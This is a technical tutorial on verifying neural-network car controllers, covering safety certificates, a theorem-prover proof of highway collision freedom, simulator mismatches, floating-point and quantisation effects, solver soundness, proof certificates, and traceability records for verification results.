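At the edge of the set, the certificate requires braking of v/2, so if the car can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, the proof holds only up to 16 metres per second. The engineer must also prove that the car stays below that speed. A certificate for higher speeds needs a safe distance that grows with the square of the speed, as stopping distance does.

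A Lyapunov function V proves that the car settles at a target state as well as that it stays in a set. V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it has to shrink by at least a fixed share κ at every step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(state)

In the lane example, V = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so the condition holds with κ = 0.75.

The α,β-CROWN verifier accepts only boxes as input regions, while the set where V is below some level ρ is usually curved. Demanding the decrease throughout a surrounding box would often fail, even for a good controller. Li and colleagues instead check that every state in the box meets at least one of these conditions:

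- V shrinks by the required share, and the next state is still in the box.
- V is at least ρ, so the state is outside the set that matters.

The engineer writes the network, the equations of motion and V as one PyTorch program. α,β-CROWN can bound the whole program, including products and sines. For continuous time, it also bounds the slope of V. Close to the target, V is almost zero, so even slightly loose bounds can make the proof fail. Li and colleagues therefore leave out a small area around the target, and the proof shows that the car reaches this area and stays in it.

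The same method can handle disturbances such as wind. Suppose gusts push the car in the lane example by up to 0.25 metres at each step. With V = |x|, the next value of V is at most 0.5V + 0.25. If V starts at or below 0.5, it never exceeds 0.5, so the car stays within half a metre of the centre.

Someone must first find the certificate, either by hand or by training a second network to serve as V or h. If the check fails, the certificate may be at fault, not the controller. The engineer also has to check the right condition. Li and colleagues describe a second kind of barrier check, which tests whether at least one permitted control input would keep the vehicle safe. In the obstacle example, that check would succeed for any car that can brake at 8, even if its network never braked.

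### A car model with a proof

The challenge in the ABZ 2025 case study, written for a conference on formal methods, was to make a safety argument for a neural network that drives a car on a highway. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a proof that holds for unlimited driving time. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Its central formula, [α]φ, means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α. In KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, a person supplies the key ideas of the proof and the prover checks every step.

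Their model has two cars of length L in one lane. In words, it is this loop:

```
repeat any number of times:
    the other car picks any acceleration it is capable of
    the controlled car's controller runs, or skips its turn
        if it last ran less than T seconds ago
    both cars move: position changes at the rate of speed,
        speed changes at the rate of acceleration
```

Neither car drives backwards or exceeds a top speed. The other car can brake at up to B. The controlled car is only guaranteed to brake at b, which may be less than B, because brakes do not always deliver full power. These constants are symbols, so the proof holds for any values that fit the model's basic conditions.

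Suppose the controlled car, with position x₁ and speed v₁, is behind the other car, with position x₂ and speed v₂. If both brake until they stop, the controlled car must still end up behind:

x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B)

This is the core of the invariant. While it holds, braking immediately avoids a collision, whatever the other car does.

An action other than braking has to leave enough room to brake at the next turn, up to T seconds later. If the car accelerates at a for T seconds and then brakes at b, it needs this much extra distance:

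(a/b + 1)(v₁T + aT²/2)

The first factor accounts for the higher speed from which the car then has to stop. With made-up values of b = 5, B = 8, L = 5 and T = 1, and both cars at 30 metres per second, the distance between the two positions must exceed these limits:

| Action | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Brake | 38.75 m |
| Keep the same speed | 68.75 m |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 89.15 m |

Prebet and colleagues proved that any controller that respects these limits never causes a collision if the car starts with enough distance to brake. KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds to check the main proof, which has roughly 21,000 steps. They also proved the case where the controlled car is in front and has to speed up in time, but they checked networks only for the case where it is behind.

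### From the proof to the network

The networks in the case study have three outputs, for braking, keeping speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest output. A method called ModelPlex turns the proved model into a formula that specifies which actions are allowed in each state. For the values above, a car 60 metres behind the other car would have to brake. At 80 metres it could also keep its speed, and at 100 metres any action would be allowed.

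If a solver proves that the network chooses an allowed action in every state of the invariant, the guarantee of collision freedom for unlimited time also applies to the car with this network. The solver only has to check one decision at a time, but the formula contains squared speeds and a complicated mix of "and" and "or", which standard network verifiers do not support. Prebet and colleagues therefore used their own tool, NCubeV, which accepts polynomials and can list every region of inputs where the network breaks the rule.

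The first network had two layers of 256 ReLUs. It had learned to drive in highway-env, the case study's simulator, and did not crash in 1,000 simulated drives. NCubeV ran for 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions with counterexamples. Starting the simulator from examples in these regions produced 538 crashes, and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. The car could have avoided all 538 by braking. An action breaks the rule if the worst behaviour of the other car could then make a crash unavoidable, so not every violation ends in a crash.

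A vehicle with an unsafe network can still drive safely if other software checks the network's actions. Prebet and colleagues tested two such checks with the same formula. A monitor lets an allowed action through and replaces any other with braking. A shield picks the allowed action the network rates highest. The table gives the results of 1,000 drives in each setting, including figures from Prebet and colleagues' conference slides. The reward is the score the network was trained to maximise.

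| Setting | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic: reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Normal traffic: crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Car ahead makes an emergency stop: reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Car ahead makes an emergency stop: crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

All these drives began in states where braking could still prevent a crash. The shield had no drawback in normal traffic, while the monitor braked more often than necessary. This is a strong result for runtime checks, although the monitor was written in Python and lacked the full method's proved translation to machine code.

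The researchers then trained a second network for the situations in which the first had failed. During training, the car ahead had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round, and 80% of the drives began in states where braking could still prevent a crash. To make the check easier, the researchers used only two layers of 16 ReLUs and assumed that the car always brakes at exactly 5 metres per second squared. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 drives with emergency stops. With up to four cars ahead, NCubeV still found 11,059 regions with counterexamples, and simulation from these regions led to 8,713 crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop. Neither network was proved safe, so the proof of collision freedom applies to the model and its rule, and to a network only while a monitor or shield enforces that rule.

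### The gap between model and simulator

The second network's counterexamples also included 221 crashes that happened even when the car braked at once, which should have been impossible according to the proof. The cause was the simulator, which calculates motion in short steps and treats the speed as constant during each one. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 90 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A simulator that takes ten steps per second and uses the speed at the start of each step adds 1.5 metres to that distance. With shorter steps, these crashes disappeared, but nearly all the crashes caused by the network remained.

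Prebet and colleagues found other differences between the written specification, which their model follows, and highway-env:

- **Actions.** In the specification, "faster" means accelerating. In the simulator's original setting, it raised a target speed, and if the target was still below the current speed, the car braked. "Slower" could likewise make the car accelerate. The researchers had to change this setting and train new networks before their rule made sense.
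- **Other drivers.** The specification allows the car ahead to brake as hard as it can. The simulator uses a model of drivers that was designed to study traffic jams, and its cars hardly ever brake hard.
- **Brakes.** The simulator always gives the controlled car full braking power, while the specification allows less.
- **Starting states.** The simulator appears to start from only a small part of the permitted states, which helps explain how a network with no crashes in 1,000 drives could have hundreds of crashes elsewhere.

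The network learned from a simulator that almost never produced emergency stops, so its training did little to prepare it for them. More test drives in the same simulator would not have exposed the fault.

The full shield checks that the state is in the invariant and that the surroundings behave as the model predicts. The simulator departed from the model so often that the second check would have switched the shield off in most states, so the researchers kept only the first. They also had to widen the speed limits in that check because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

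Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong because the specification supported the model. They admit this is not always the right choice. A manufacturer would have to compare both with a real car, and this study did not use one.

### Assumptions behind every closed-loop proof

A closed-loop proof can be no better than its description of the world outside the network. The engineer has to make the same four assumptions whether the proof uses reachable sets, a certificate or a theorem prover. The figures in the table use the values from the highway example, with both cars at 30 metres per second.

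| Assumption | In the highway proof | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion | The car brakes at b or more as soon as it receives the command | On a wet road, b might be 4 instead of 5, which lengthens the stopping distance from 90 to 112.5 metres |
| Sensor error | The controller receives the true positions and speeds | If both speeds are wrong by 0.5 metres per second in the unfavourable direction, the minimum distance for braking grows by about 5 metres |
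| Other drivers | There is one lane, and the car ahead never brakes harder than B | Another car cuts in at 20 metres, closer than the proof allows |
| Timing | The controller runs at least once every T seconds and acts on current data | If T is really 2 seconds instead of 1, keeping the same speed needs another 30 metres |

The methods make different assumptions about timing. The discrete reachability proofs cover the state only at each time step. If the step is a tenth of a second, a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres between steps, and the proof could miss a collision in that interval. The barrier condition assumes that the controller reacts continuously. The highway model covers every moment and allows irregular reaction times, but it leaves out the delay between taking a sensor reading and acting on it.

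Engineers can weaken most of these assumptions by adding uncertainty to the model, such as a range for the braking power or an error model for perception. The car then has to keep a larger distance, and the network may be harder to verify. With too much uncertainty, no useful controller would pass. The model must always limit the other driver's behaviour, because no controller can avoid every collision with a driver who is trying to cause one.

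The car can also check some of the assumptions while it drives. For example, it can detect that the car ahead is braking harder than B, which means the proof no longer applies. By then, however, the distance may already be too short.

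## Checking that the proof holds for the deployed software

The proofs so far are about a formula evaluated with exact real numbers. The car runs a program that rounds after almost every operation, and other software prepares its inputs and passes on its outputs. To claim anything about the car, the engineer has to show that these differences are too small to make the proven property fail, or check the program itself.

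In the braking example, the network's smallest output y in the region is exactly 0.3, so a solver can prove y ≥ 0.25 with a margin of 0.05. It can also prove y ≥ 0.3, but with no margin.

### Where the model and the program differ

| Difference | Example | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Export to ONNX | The engineer exports the network with batch normalisation still in training mode | The proof is about a different function |
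| Pre-processing | The car scales its sensor readings differently from the query | The proof holds, but for other physical situations |
| Post-processing | Later software smooths the braking command | The brakes may receive a command that breaks the property |
| Number format | The program uses 32-bit numbers | The output shifts slightly, which matters if the margin is small |
| Order of operations | A graphics processor adds the terms of a sum in parallel | The output can change from one run to the next |
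| Quantisation | The chip stores weights and node values as 8-bit integers | The output can shift enough to use up a moderate margin |
| Compiler and chip | The compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds only once | The same source code gives different outputs on two computers |

A margin does not protect against the first three. Suppose x₁ = 0.3 stands for a gap of 30 metres, because gaps in the training data were divided by 100. If the car's software divides by 80 instead, the same gap reaches the network as 0.375, which is outside the region. With a closing speed of x₂ = 0.6, the network then outputs 0.225, and the car brakes too weakly even though the proof is correct. Tests can catch this kind of mistake quickly, since a wrong scale affects nearly every input.

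### How much margin rounding needs

In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. The braking network needs only a few operations on small numbers, so its total error is below one millionth. That is far too small to invalidate the proof of y ≥ 0.25, but it may invalidate the proof of y ≥ 0.3, because any error that lowers the output at the worst input violates that property.

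Quantisation causes larger errors. Suppose a chip rounds each input to the nearest step of 1/127. Then x₂ = 0.6 is 76.2 steps and becomes 76, while x₁ = 0.3 is 38.1 steps and becomes 38. The output is 38 steps, or about 0.299, so y ≥ 0.3 is false. The other property still holds, because rounding moves each input by at most half a step, or about 0.004, and the output changes by at most twice that, so y stays above 0.29.

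For larger networks, numerical analysis offers a standard bound. When a computer adds up n products of weights and values, its result differs from the exact sum by at most about

n × 2⁻²⁴ × (|w₁v₁| + |w₂v₂| + ... + |wₙvₙ|)

in 32-bit arithmetic, whatever the order of the additions. An engineer can widen each node's limits by this amount during bound propagation, so that the final limits also cover the rounded computation. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the factor in front of the brackets is about 0.0002. Later layers can multiply the error, so a deep network needs more margin than a shallow one.

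Some properties leave no margin for rounding error. Monotonicity requires one output to be no greater than another, and the two can be almost equal. Manino, Farias and colleagues give an example in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) using SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). In real arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. An engineer who needs monotonicity in the car should therefore allow a small tolerance, such as f(d, v, r) ≤ f(d′, v, r) + 0.001 for the following-distance controller.

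### When the order of additions changes the answer

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on its order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack. They hid nodes with such sums in a classifier of handwritten digits, so that a certain precision or order of additions would make the network give wrong answers. The classifier was right on 98.11% of test images normally and on 0.11% once triggered. Changing the number of images processed at once could be enough to trigger it. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, one of the networks failed when it received the images one at a time but worked when it received them in batches of ten.

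They then gave five such networks to eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds. A verifier that is sound for the deployed program should not have certified any image. Yet all eight certified images for the network whose behavior depends on precision and for the hardest of the three whose behavior depends on the order of operations. The verifiers are designed to bound the output in exact arithmetic, and they do so correctly, but Szász and colleagues prove that such bounds need not contain the output of the running program.

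The attack requires someone to plant enormous weights, and a network trained in the ordinary way is unlikely to contain such sums. The standard bound above would also expose them. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, it gives a possible error of about 6, which easily covers both 0 and 1. The result matters most to a manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier. The hardest trigger never fired in the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried, but they argue that verifiers should still cover it because it is very hard to list every order of operations a complex system might use.

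Their paper identifies a case in which existing methods are enough, though it doesn't offer a verifier that solves the problem. If the program always adds in the same known order, bound propagation that uses that order and the same precision and rounding rules is sound for the program too. Without a known order, the verifier would have to find the worst one, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. A car manufacturer chooses its own hardware and software, so it can insist on a fixed order, though it may lose some speed.

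### What an ONNX file leaves undefined

An ONNX file contains a network's weights and a list of operations, but Manino and colleagues point out that the format does not necessarily fix the order of the arithmetic. More generally, ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no precise mathematical definition of the function each file represents. Two programs can therefore give different outputs for the same file and input without either being clearly wrong.

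This is awkward for VNN-LIB, whose queries refer to ONNX files. Roy and colleagues handle it with what they call a network theory, a list of everything about a model format that the query language depends on. It includes the available number types and their possible values, the function that each model computes, and the meaning of comparison and arithmetic. VNN-LIB 2.0 refers only to this list. When a new version of ONNX adds a number type, somebody has to update the network theory, but the query language stays the same. A simple change to the network theory also gives the version with exact real numbers.

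Someone could now prove that a solver is correct relative to a given network theory, but the result would apply to a car only if the car's software computes what that theory describes. Roy and colleagues stress that engineers should record the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions used in each check, because some currently leave them out.

A working group formed in 2024 is developing the ONNX Safety-Related Profile, which is meant to define the semantics of a subset of ONNX. According to Roy and colleagues, the group had announced no release date as of 2026. Until the profile is released, an engineer has to treat a particular program as the definition, such as a fixed version of ONNX Runtime or the C code generated from the ONNX file.

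### Checking a quantised network bit by bit

If the car runs a network in integer arithmetic, the engineer can check that network directly. A bit-exact check models every number as a fixed-length string of bits and includes every rounding step. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does It Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, did this with an SMT solver that works on bit strings. They found that quantising a network can make it lose or gain robustness. Using more bits doesn't always make the network more robust, so a proof for a 10-bit version does not carry over to a 12-bit version.

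Bit-exact verification is harder in theory. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that it is PSPACE-hard when the property is also a formula about bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe it also contains harder ones.

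The result matters less for any one chip, because the extra hardness comes from number formats that may grow with the problem. With a fixed 8-bit format, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once, which keeps the problem in NP. In practice, the larger obstacle is that a bit-exact model has no simple linear pieces, so the fast methods based on linear bounds don't apply to it directly.

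Integer addition also has the advantage of giving the same result in any order, as long as no sum overflows. Szász and colleagues mention that fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled integers, could allow proofs that hold for the running program, because its rounding error has a known bound.

### Checking the C code

Software verifiers are general tools that analyse programs, including their rounding, memory use and library calls. In principle, they could prove a property of the exact code deployed in a car. To measure how close verifiers are to doing this, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 short C programs that range from a single activation function to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property, and for nearly all the programs the researchers know in advance whether the property holds. For functions of one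 variable, they determined this by trying every possible 32-bit input.

Eight verifiers were given 900 seconds of processor time per program. On average, they reached the right verdict on 11% of the programs, the wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
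| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

Only PeSCo produced false proofs, the more dangerous kind of error. ESBMC performed well, but Manino and colleagues all help develop it. They say they made no changes to it for the study.

Many of the errors involve C's mathematical library, which computes functions such as the exponential. The C language does not specify the exact results of these functions, and verifiers often make their own assumptions about them. When the researchers gave the verifiers the source code of one such library, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on the affected programs disappeared. CPAchecker and PeSCo gave more verdicts than before, but most of those were wrong.

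Network size is the main limit on software verifiers. On average, the verifiers were right on 42% of the programs with a single small layer, but on fewer than 10% in each category of whole networks. In one of these categories, which contains controllers with layers of 64 to 256 nodes for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, CBMC settled 80 of the 296 programs and no other verifier settled any. For now, it makes more sense to use a software verifier on individual parts of the program, such as the scaling code and the function for a single layer, and to rely on a margin for the network as a whole.

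The benchmark also gives some evidence about how often verdicts about the model also hold for the code. Manino and colleagues took 208 properties for which VNN-COMP tools had found counterexamples and ran those counterexamples through C versions of the networks. For 206 of the properties, at least one counterexample still violated the property. This result is reassuring about counterexamples, but there is no similarly quick test for a proof.

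### Wrong verdicts from solvers

A solver can also return a wrong result for the model it is given. Ladner and colleagues report failures for eight tools in VNN-COMP 2026, ranging from 1 each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 955 for Agate, with 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate's entry, for example, had a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

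The right answer to a query in the competition is usually unknown, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. In earlier years, a counterexample could violate the constraints by a small tolerance, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. In the braking example, an input with x₁ = 0.3001 is just outside the region and gives y = 0.2999, which seems to refute the true property y ≥ 0.3.

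The 2026 rules are stricter. The input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but no other tool loses any. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds. When a property has no margin, a counterexample could count as valid because of rounding alone, even though the property is true in exact arithmetic.

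A false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, one of the entrants, reports a property as proved when a search based on sampled inputs finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". On the 21 queries about generated road scenes, SobolBox received credit for nine proofs and penalties for two other answers. One of the nine was on the only query that α,β-CROWN could not settle. That answer may well be right, but no proof supports it.

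Marabou, a tool with a sound method, had a similar problem. In 2023, it reported proofs for every query in the vision transformer benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. ACT's 200 proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 may be correct, but this history is a good reason to check them.

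Rounding inside a solver can also cause errors. Szász and colleagues ran an older attack by Zombori and colleagues, which targets the verifier's arithmetic instead of the deployed network. Three tools based on optimisation solvers gave wrong results under this attack, including MIPVerify, the MILP tool by Tjeng and colleagues.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Queries with known answers can reveal such errors. The SAT ReLU benchmark, for example, uses networks built from 3-SAT problems. In the version for NeuroCodeBench, Manino and colleagues make a formula with a solution by choosing the solution first and adding only clauses that it satisfies. To make a formula without a solution, they start from the contradiction "A and not A" and repeatedly replace a clause C with the pair "C or B" and "C or not B", which together mean the same as C. All ten of PeSCo's false proofs were on networks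 built from these formulas.

SAT ReLU networks look nothing like trained ones, so they may not trigger the same bugs. Zhou and colleagues instead train networks with hidden counterexamples. For half of the images in each dataset, they pick a slightly altered copy and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while training it to classify other altered copies correctly. They keep the margin small because a search that follows the network's gradients would easily find a strong misclassification. They then discard any planted counterexample that a stronger search can find. The other images have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every query has one.

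The full benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Some of the benchmark's designers also work on α,β-CROWN.

VNN-COMP has used smaller versions since 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* states that every query in that year's version had a counterexample. This makes a false proof easy to recognise, but it also tells developers the answer. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth in future competitions.

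These benchmarks can reveal a bug but can't show that a solver has none. An engineer can still use them to screen the exact solver version and settings the project uses. A property known to be false on the real network, such as y ≥ 0.31 for the braking network, is also worth running as a test.

### Proof certificates

A more direct approach is to check each verdict. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but the engineer has to trust an "unsatisfiable" verdict unless the solver also produces a proof certificate, which is a record of its reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check.

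For linear constraints, the method uses Farkas' lemma, which says that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some of them can always be multiplied by non-negative numbers and added up to give an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. The multipliers are the certificate. Finding them may take a long time, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

To certify the braking property, we have to show that y ≤ 0.25 is impossible in the region. The first ReLU is always active, so only the second needs a split. If it is inactive, y = x₂ − x₁, and the certificate is

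```
1 × (x₂ ≥ 0.6)
1 × (−x₁ ≥ −0.3)
sum: x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.3
```

The sum means that y ≥ 0.3, and subtracting y ≤ 0.25 leaves 0 ≥ 0.05, which is false. If the second ReLU is active, y = 0.5x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 0.5, and the multipliers change to 0.5 and 1.5:

```
0.5 × (x₂ ≥ 0.6)
1.5 × (−x₁ ≥ −0.3)
sum: 0.5x₂ − 1.5x₁ ≥ −0.15
```

Adding 0.5 to both sides gives y ≥ 0.35, another contradiction. The certificate consists of the split, the two lists of multipliers and the reason the first ReLU is always active.

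Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The solver records a tree in which each branching point is a ReLU that it split, and each end point has the multipliers for that case. It also records how it used the ReLUs to tighten limits. In tests on the ACAS Xu networks, this worked in almost all cases and added little time. If rounding has spoiled some of the multipliers, the sum no longer gives a contradiction and the check fails, so the engineer gets no proof instead of a false one.

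We then have to trust the checker, and the original one was a C++ program that could have bugs and rounding errors of its own. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the query has no solution.

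Certificates can become very large, because every case needs its own multipliers. Researchers have recently looked for ways to reduce the size or to certify larger networks:

- *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), by Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, removes facts that the solver derived but did not need for the final contradiction.
- *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), by Elboher, Isac and colleagues, splits the work in two. One proof covers a smaller network, and another shows that the result carries over to the original.
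- *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2026), by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, records only which ReLUs the solver split and leaves the checker to confirm each case. Different solvers can produce this format, but the checker has more work to do.

The fast tools that lead VNN-COMP don't yet have to supply certificates. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition.

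Even a perfect certificate covers only the constraints that the solver encoded. If the solver parsed the ONNX file incorrectly, or the engineer used the wrong scale for the gap, the certificate would still pass. It also holds only for exact arithmetic, so it doesn't protect against the backdoors described by Szász and colleagues.

### The checks in order

Most of the cheap checks come first, since a failure there would waste the work that follows.

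1. Fix the network file, the program that will run it and the hardware, and record their versions along with the solver's.
2. Export the network in evaluation mode, then compare its outputs with those of the training software on many inputs, including the corners of the region.
3. Send a few physical situations, such as a gap of 30 metres, through the car's complete software, and compare the network's inputs and the final command with values worked out by hand.
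4. Test the solver on SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench and a version of the property that is known to be false.
5. Run the real query, then tighten the limit until the proof fails, to find the margin.
6. Bound the rounding error for the car's number format and compare it with the margin. If the order of additions can vary, use a bound that holds for every order.
7. If the car runs a quantised network, check that network directly or prove a bound on its difference from the original.
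8. Use a software verifier on the scaling code and other small functions around the network.
9. For the most important properties, obtain a certificate and check it with a separate program. If the solver cannot produce one, repeat the query with an independently written solver.
10. Run the inputs with the smallest margins on the car's own computer.
11. State the final claim for that specific build and hardware, including the margin that remains after rounding.

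## Linking the result to requirements, data and model versions

A claim about one build on one computer is useful only while people can still tell which build it was. A year later, the engineer who ran the solver may have left, leaving only a spreadsheet entry that reads "braking property: proved". The braking network outputs at least 0.25 for every x₁ up to 0.3, but its output could fall to 0.05 if the region extended to x₁ = 0.5. The entry could also refer to a network that the manufacturer has since retrained, or to the verdict of an unsound tool such as SobolBox. A reader has to know which network, region, assumptions, solver and requirement "proved" refers to.

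### Items and links

Engineers keep this information together by giving every item an identifier and connecting the items with typed trace links. For a solver result, the items are the hazard, the requirement, the operational design domain, the dataset version, the training run, the network file, the query, the extracted model, the solver run, the certificate and the binary (the compiled program in the car). Most of the connections use one of five link types.

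| Link | Meaning | Braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Derives from | One item comes from another | The requirement derives from the hazard of hitting the car ahead |
| Satisfies | An engineer claims that a design meets a requirement | The network file satisfies the braking requirement |
| Verifies | A piece of evidence checks that claim | The solver run verifies the braking requirement |
| Approximates with error e | A substitute model stays within e of the network | g = x₂ − x₁ approximates the network with error 0.15 |
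| Compiled from | A build tool turned one file into another | The car's braking program, compiled from the network file |

If a solver times out, the "satisfies" claim remains, but there is no proof to support a "verifies" link. SysML, the standard modelling language in systems engineering, has a "verify" link of this kind. It also has a general-purpose "trace" link, but *Digital requirements engineering with an INCOSE-derived SysML meta-model* (2024) reports that this link is discouraged because it is ambiguous.

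In *Safety Evidence Traceability*, Nair, de la Vara and colleagues give a longer list of links, developed in a European project on cars, aircraft and railways. It includes links from an item to its earlier versions, the technique that produced it and the person who approved it. A link can also record that one piece of evidence challenges another about the same claim. If a second solver found a counterexample to the braking property, the team should link it to the same requirement as the proof and keep both until someone finds out which is wrong.

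### A record for the braking proof

The record below covers the braking proof. Its identifiers, hashes, version numbers and scale for the closing speed are made up. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Full SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters, so the record shows only their ends.

```
requirement:      REQ-17, version 3
  text:           brake with strength 0.25 or more when the gap is
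                  0 to 30 m and the closing speed is 12 to 20 m/s
  derives from:   hazard HZ-4, hitting the car ahead
  domain:         ODD-2, dry motorway
network file:     braking.onnx, sha256 9c41...e07b
  operator set:   ONNX 17
  derives from:   training run TR-88
  dataset:        GAPS version 6, sha256 51d0...a93f
query:            req17.vnnlib, sha256 c2b8...14d6
  scaling:        x1 = gap in m / 100
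                  x2 = closing speed in m/s / 20
  region:         0 <= x1 <= 0.3 and 0.6 <= x2 <= 1
  negated output: y <= 0.25
extracted model:  exact encoding in real arithmetic, error 0
solver run:       RUN-412, Marabou 2.0.0, seed 1
  timeout:        600 s (used 0.2 s)
  verdict:        unsat
  margin:         0.04 (0.29 proved, 0.31 refuted)
certificate:      sha256 7e5a...b390, accepted by separate checker
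binary:           brake_ctl.bin, sha256 08f3...6cc1
  compiled from:  braking.onnx
  number format:  32-bit floating point
  rounding error: at most 0.000001
assumptions:      the readings that reach the network are correct;
                  later software never weakens the command
```

The operator-set number fixes which revision of each ONNX operation the file uses. Revisions can change the mathematics. For example, from operator set 13 onwards, softmax works along a different dimension of its input by default. The timeout makes no difference to a proof, but after an "unknown" result the next engineer can see from it how long the solver ran. The margin is 0.04 rather than the true 0.05 because the engineer ran the solver at 0.29 and 0.31 but not in between.

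### Tools that keep part of the record

The Vehicle language, which translated the cross-wind property into solver queries, can save its results in a folder called a verification cache. According to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, the cache contains the queries, the verdict on each property and any counterexamples, along with the path and hash of the specification, the networks and the datasets. It also contains a plan for working out the status of the original property from the verdicts on the separate queries. The `validate` command later finds the networks and datasets, rehashes them and fails if anything has changed.

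Proof assistants can use the cache too. Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* explains that the proof assistant Rocq accepts a solver's result as a proved step only if the recorded hashes still match. If someone swaps the network file, Rocq no longer accepts the proof about the car until the solver has checked the new file.

The cache is the most complete working example of such a record for neural networks, but it has gaps. Its listed contents do not include the solver's version or timeout. Vehicle also loads the network from disk repeatedly during a run and does not detect changes to the file between loads, so the engineer should work on a read-only copy. Moving or renaming a file makes validation fail even if its contents are the same.

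VNVSPEC covers more of the chain but has been demonstrated less with solvers. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) describes the software, which was built to connect requirements with the tests that developers already run. Each piece of evidence is a record with a requirement, a verdict and a kind, such as "test" or "formal proof". The software rejects links that form a loop so that a requirement can't serve as evidence for itself.

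One of their examples uses CROWN, a bound propagation method, to check that a score stays above 0.35 when each pixel of an image changes by up to 8/255. The verdict is "pass" if the bound proves this for every image, and "inconclusive" if the bound is too loose for even one. Only a counterexample would justify "fail". This is the right way to record results from an incomplete method. However, the example is a code listing without results, and the evidence it stores includes the size of the change and the worst bound but no hash of the network. Arief and colleagues evaluated the tool only on its own specification, with 36 requirements and 449 tests.

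VNVSPEC's typed links would connect a requirement to its tests even if the requirement were wrong. Another requirement in the same example rejects images whose "blur metric", the variance of the Laplacian, is above 0.35. That variance is normally high for sharp images and low for blurred ones, so, read literally, the requirement rejects sharp images.

### Connecting separate tools with OSLC

In most companies, the requirements, the training runs, the solver's output and the compiled binaries are in different programs, often from different vendors. Open Services for Lifecycle Collaboration (OSLC) is a standard for linking them without copying everything into one database. Each item becomes a web resource with its own address, and other tools fetch it over HTTP, like a web page. The description of the item uses the Resource Description Framework (RDF), in which every fact has a subject, a predicate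 and an object. Part of the braking record would look like this:

```
run:412      ev:verifies      req:17-v3
run:412      ev:derivesFrom   query:c2b8
run:412      ev:derivesFrom   net:9c41
net:9c41     ev:derivesFrom   train:88
train:88     ev:derivesFrom   data:gaps-v6
bin:08f3     ev:compiledFrom  net:9c41
```

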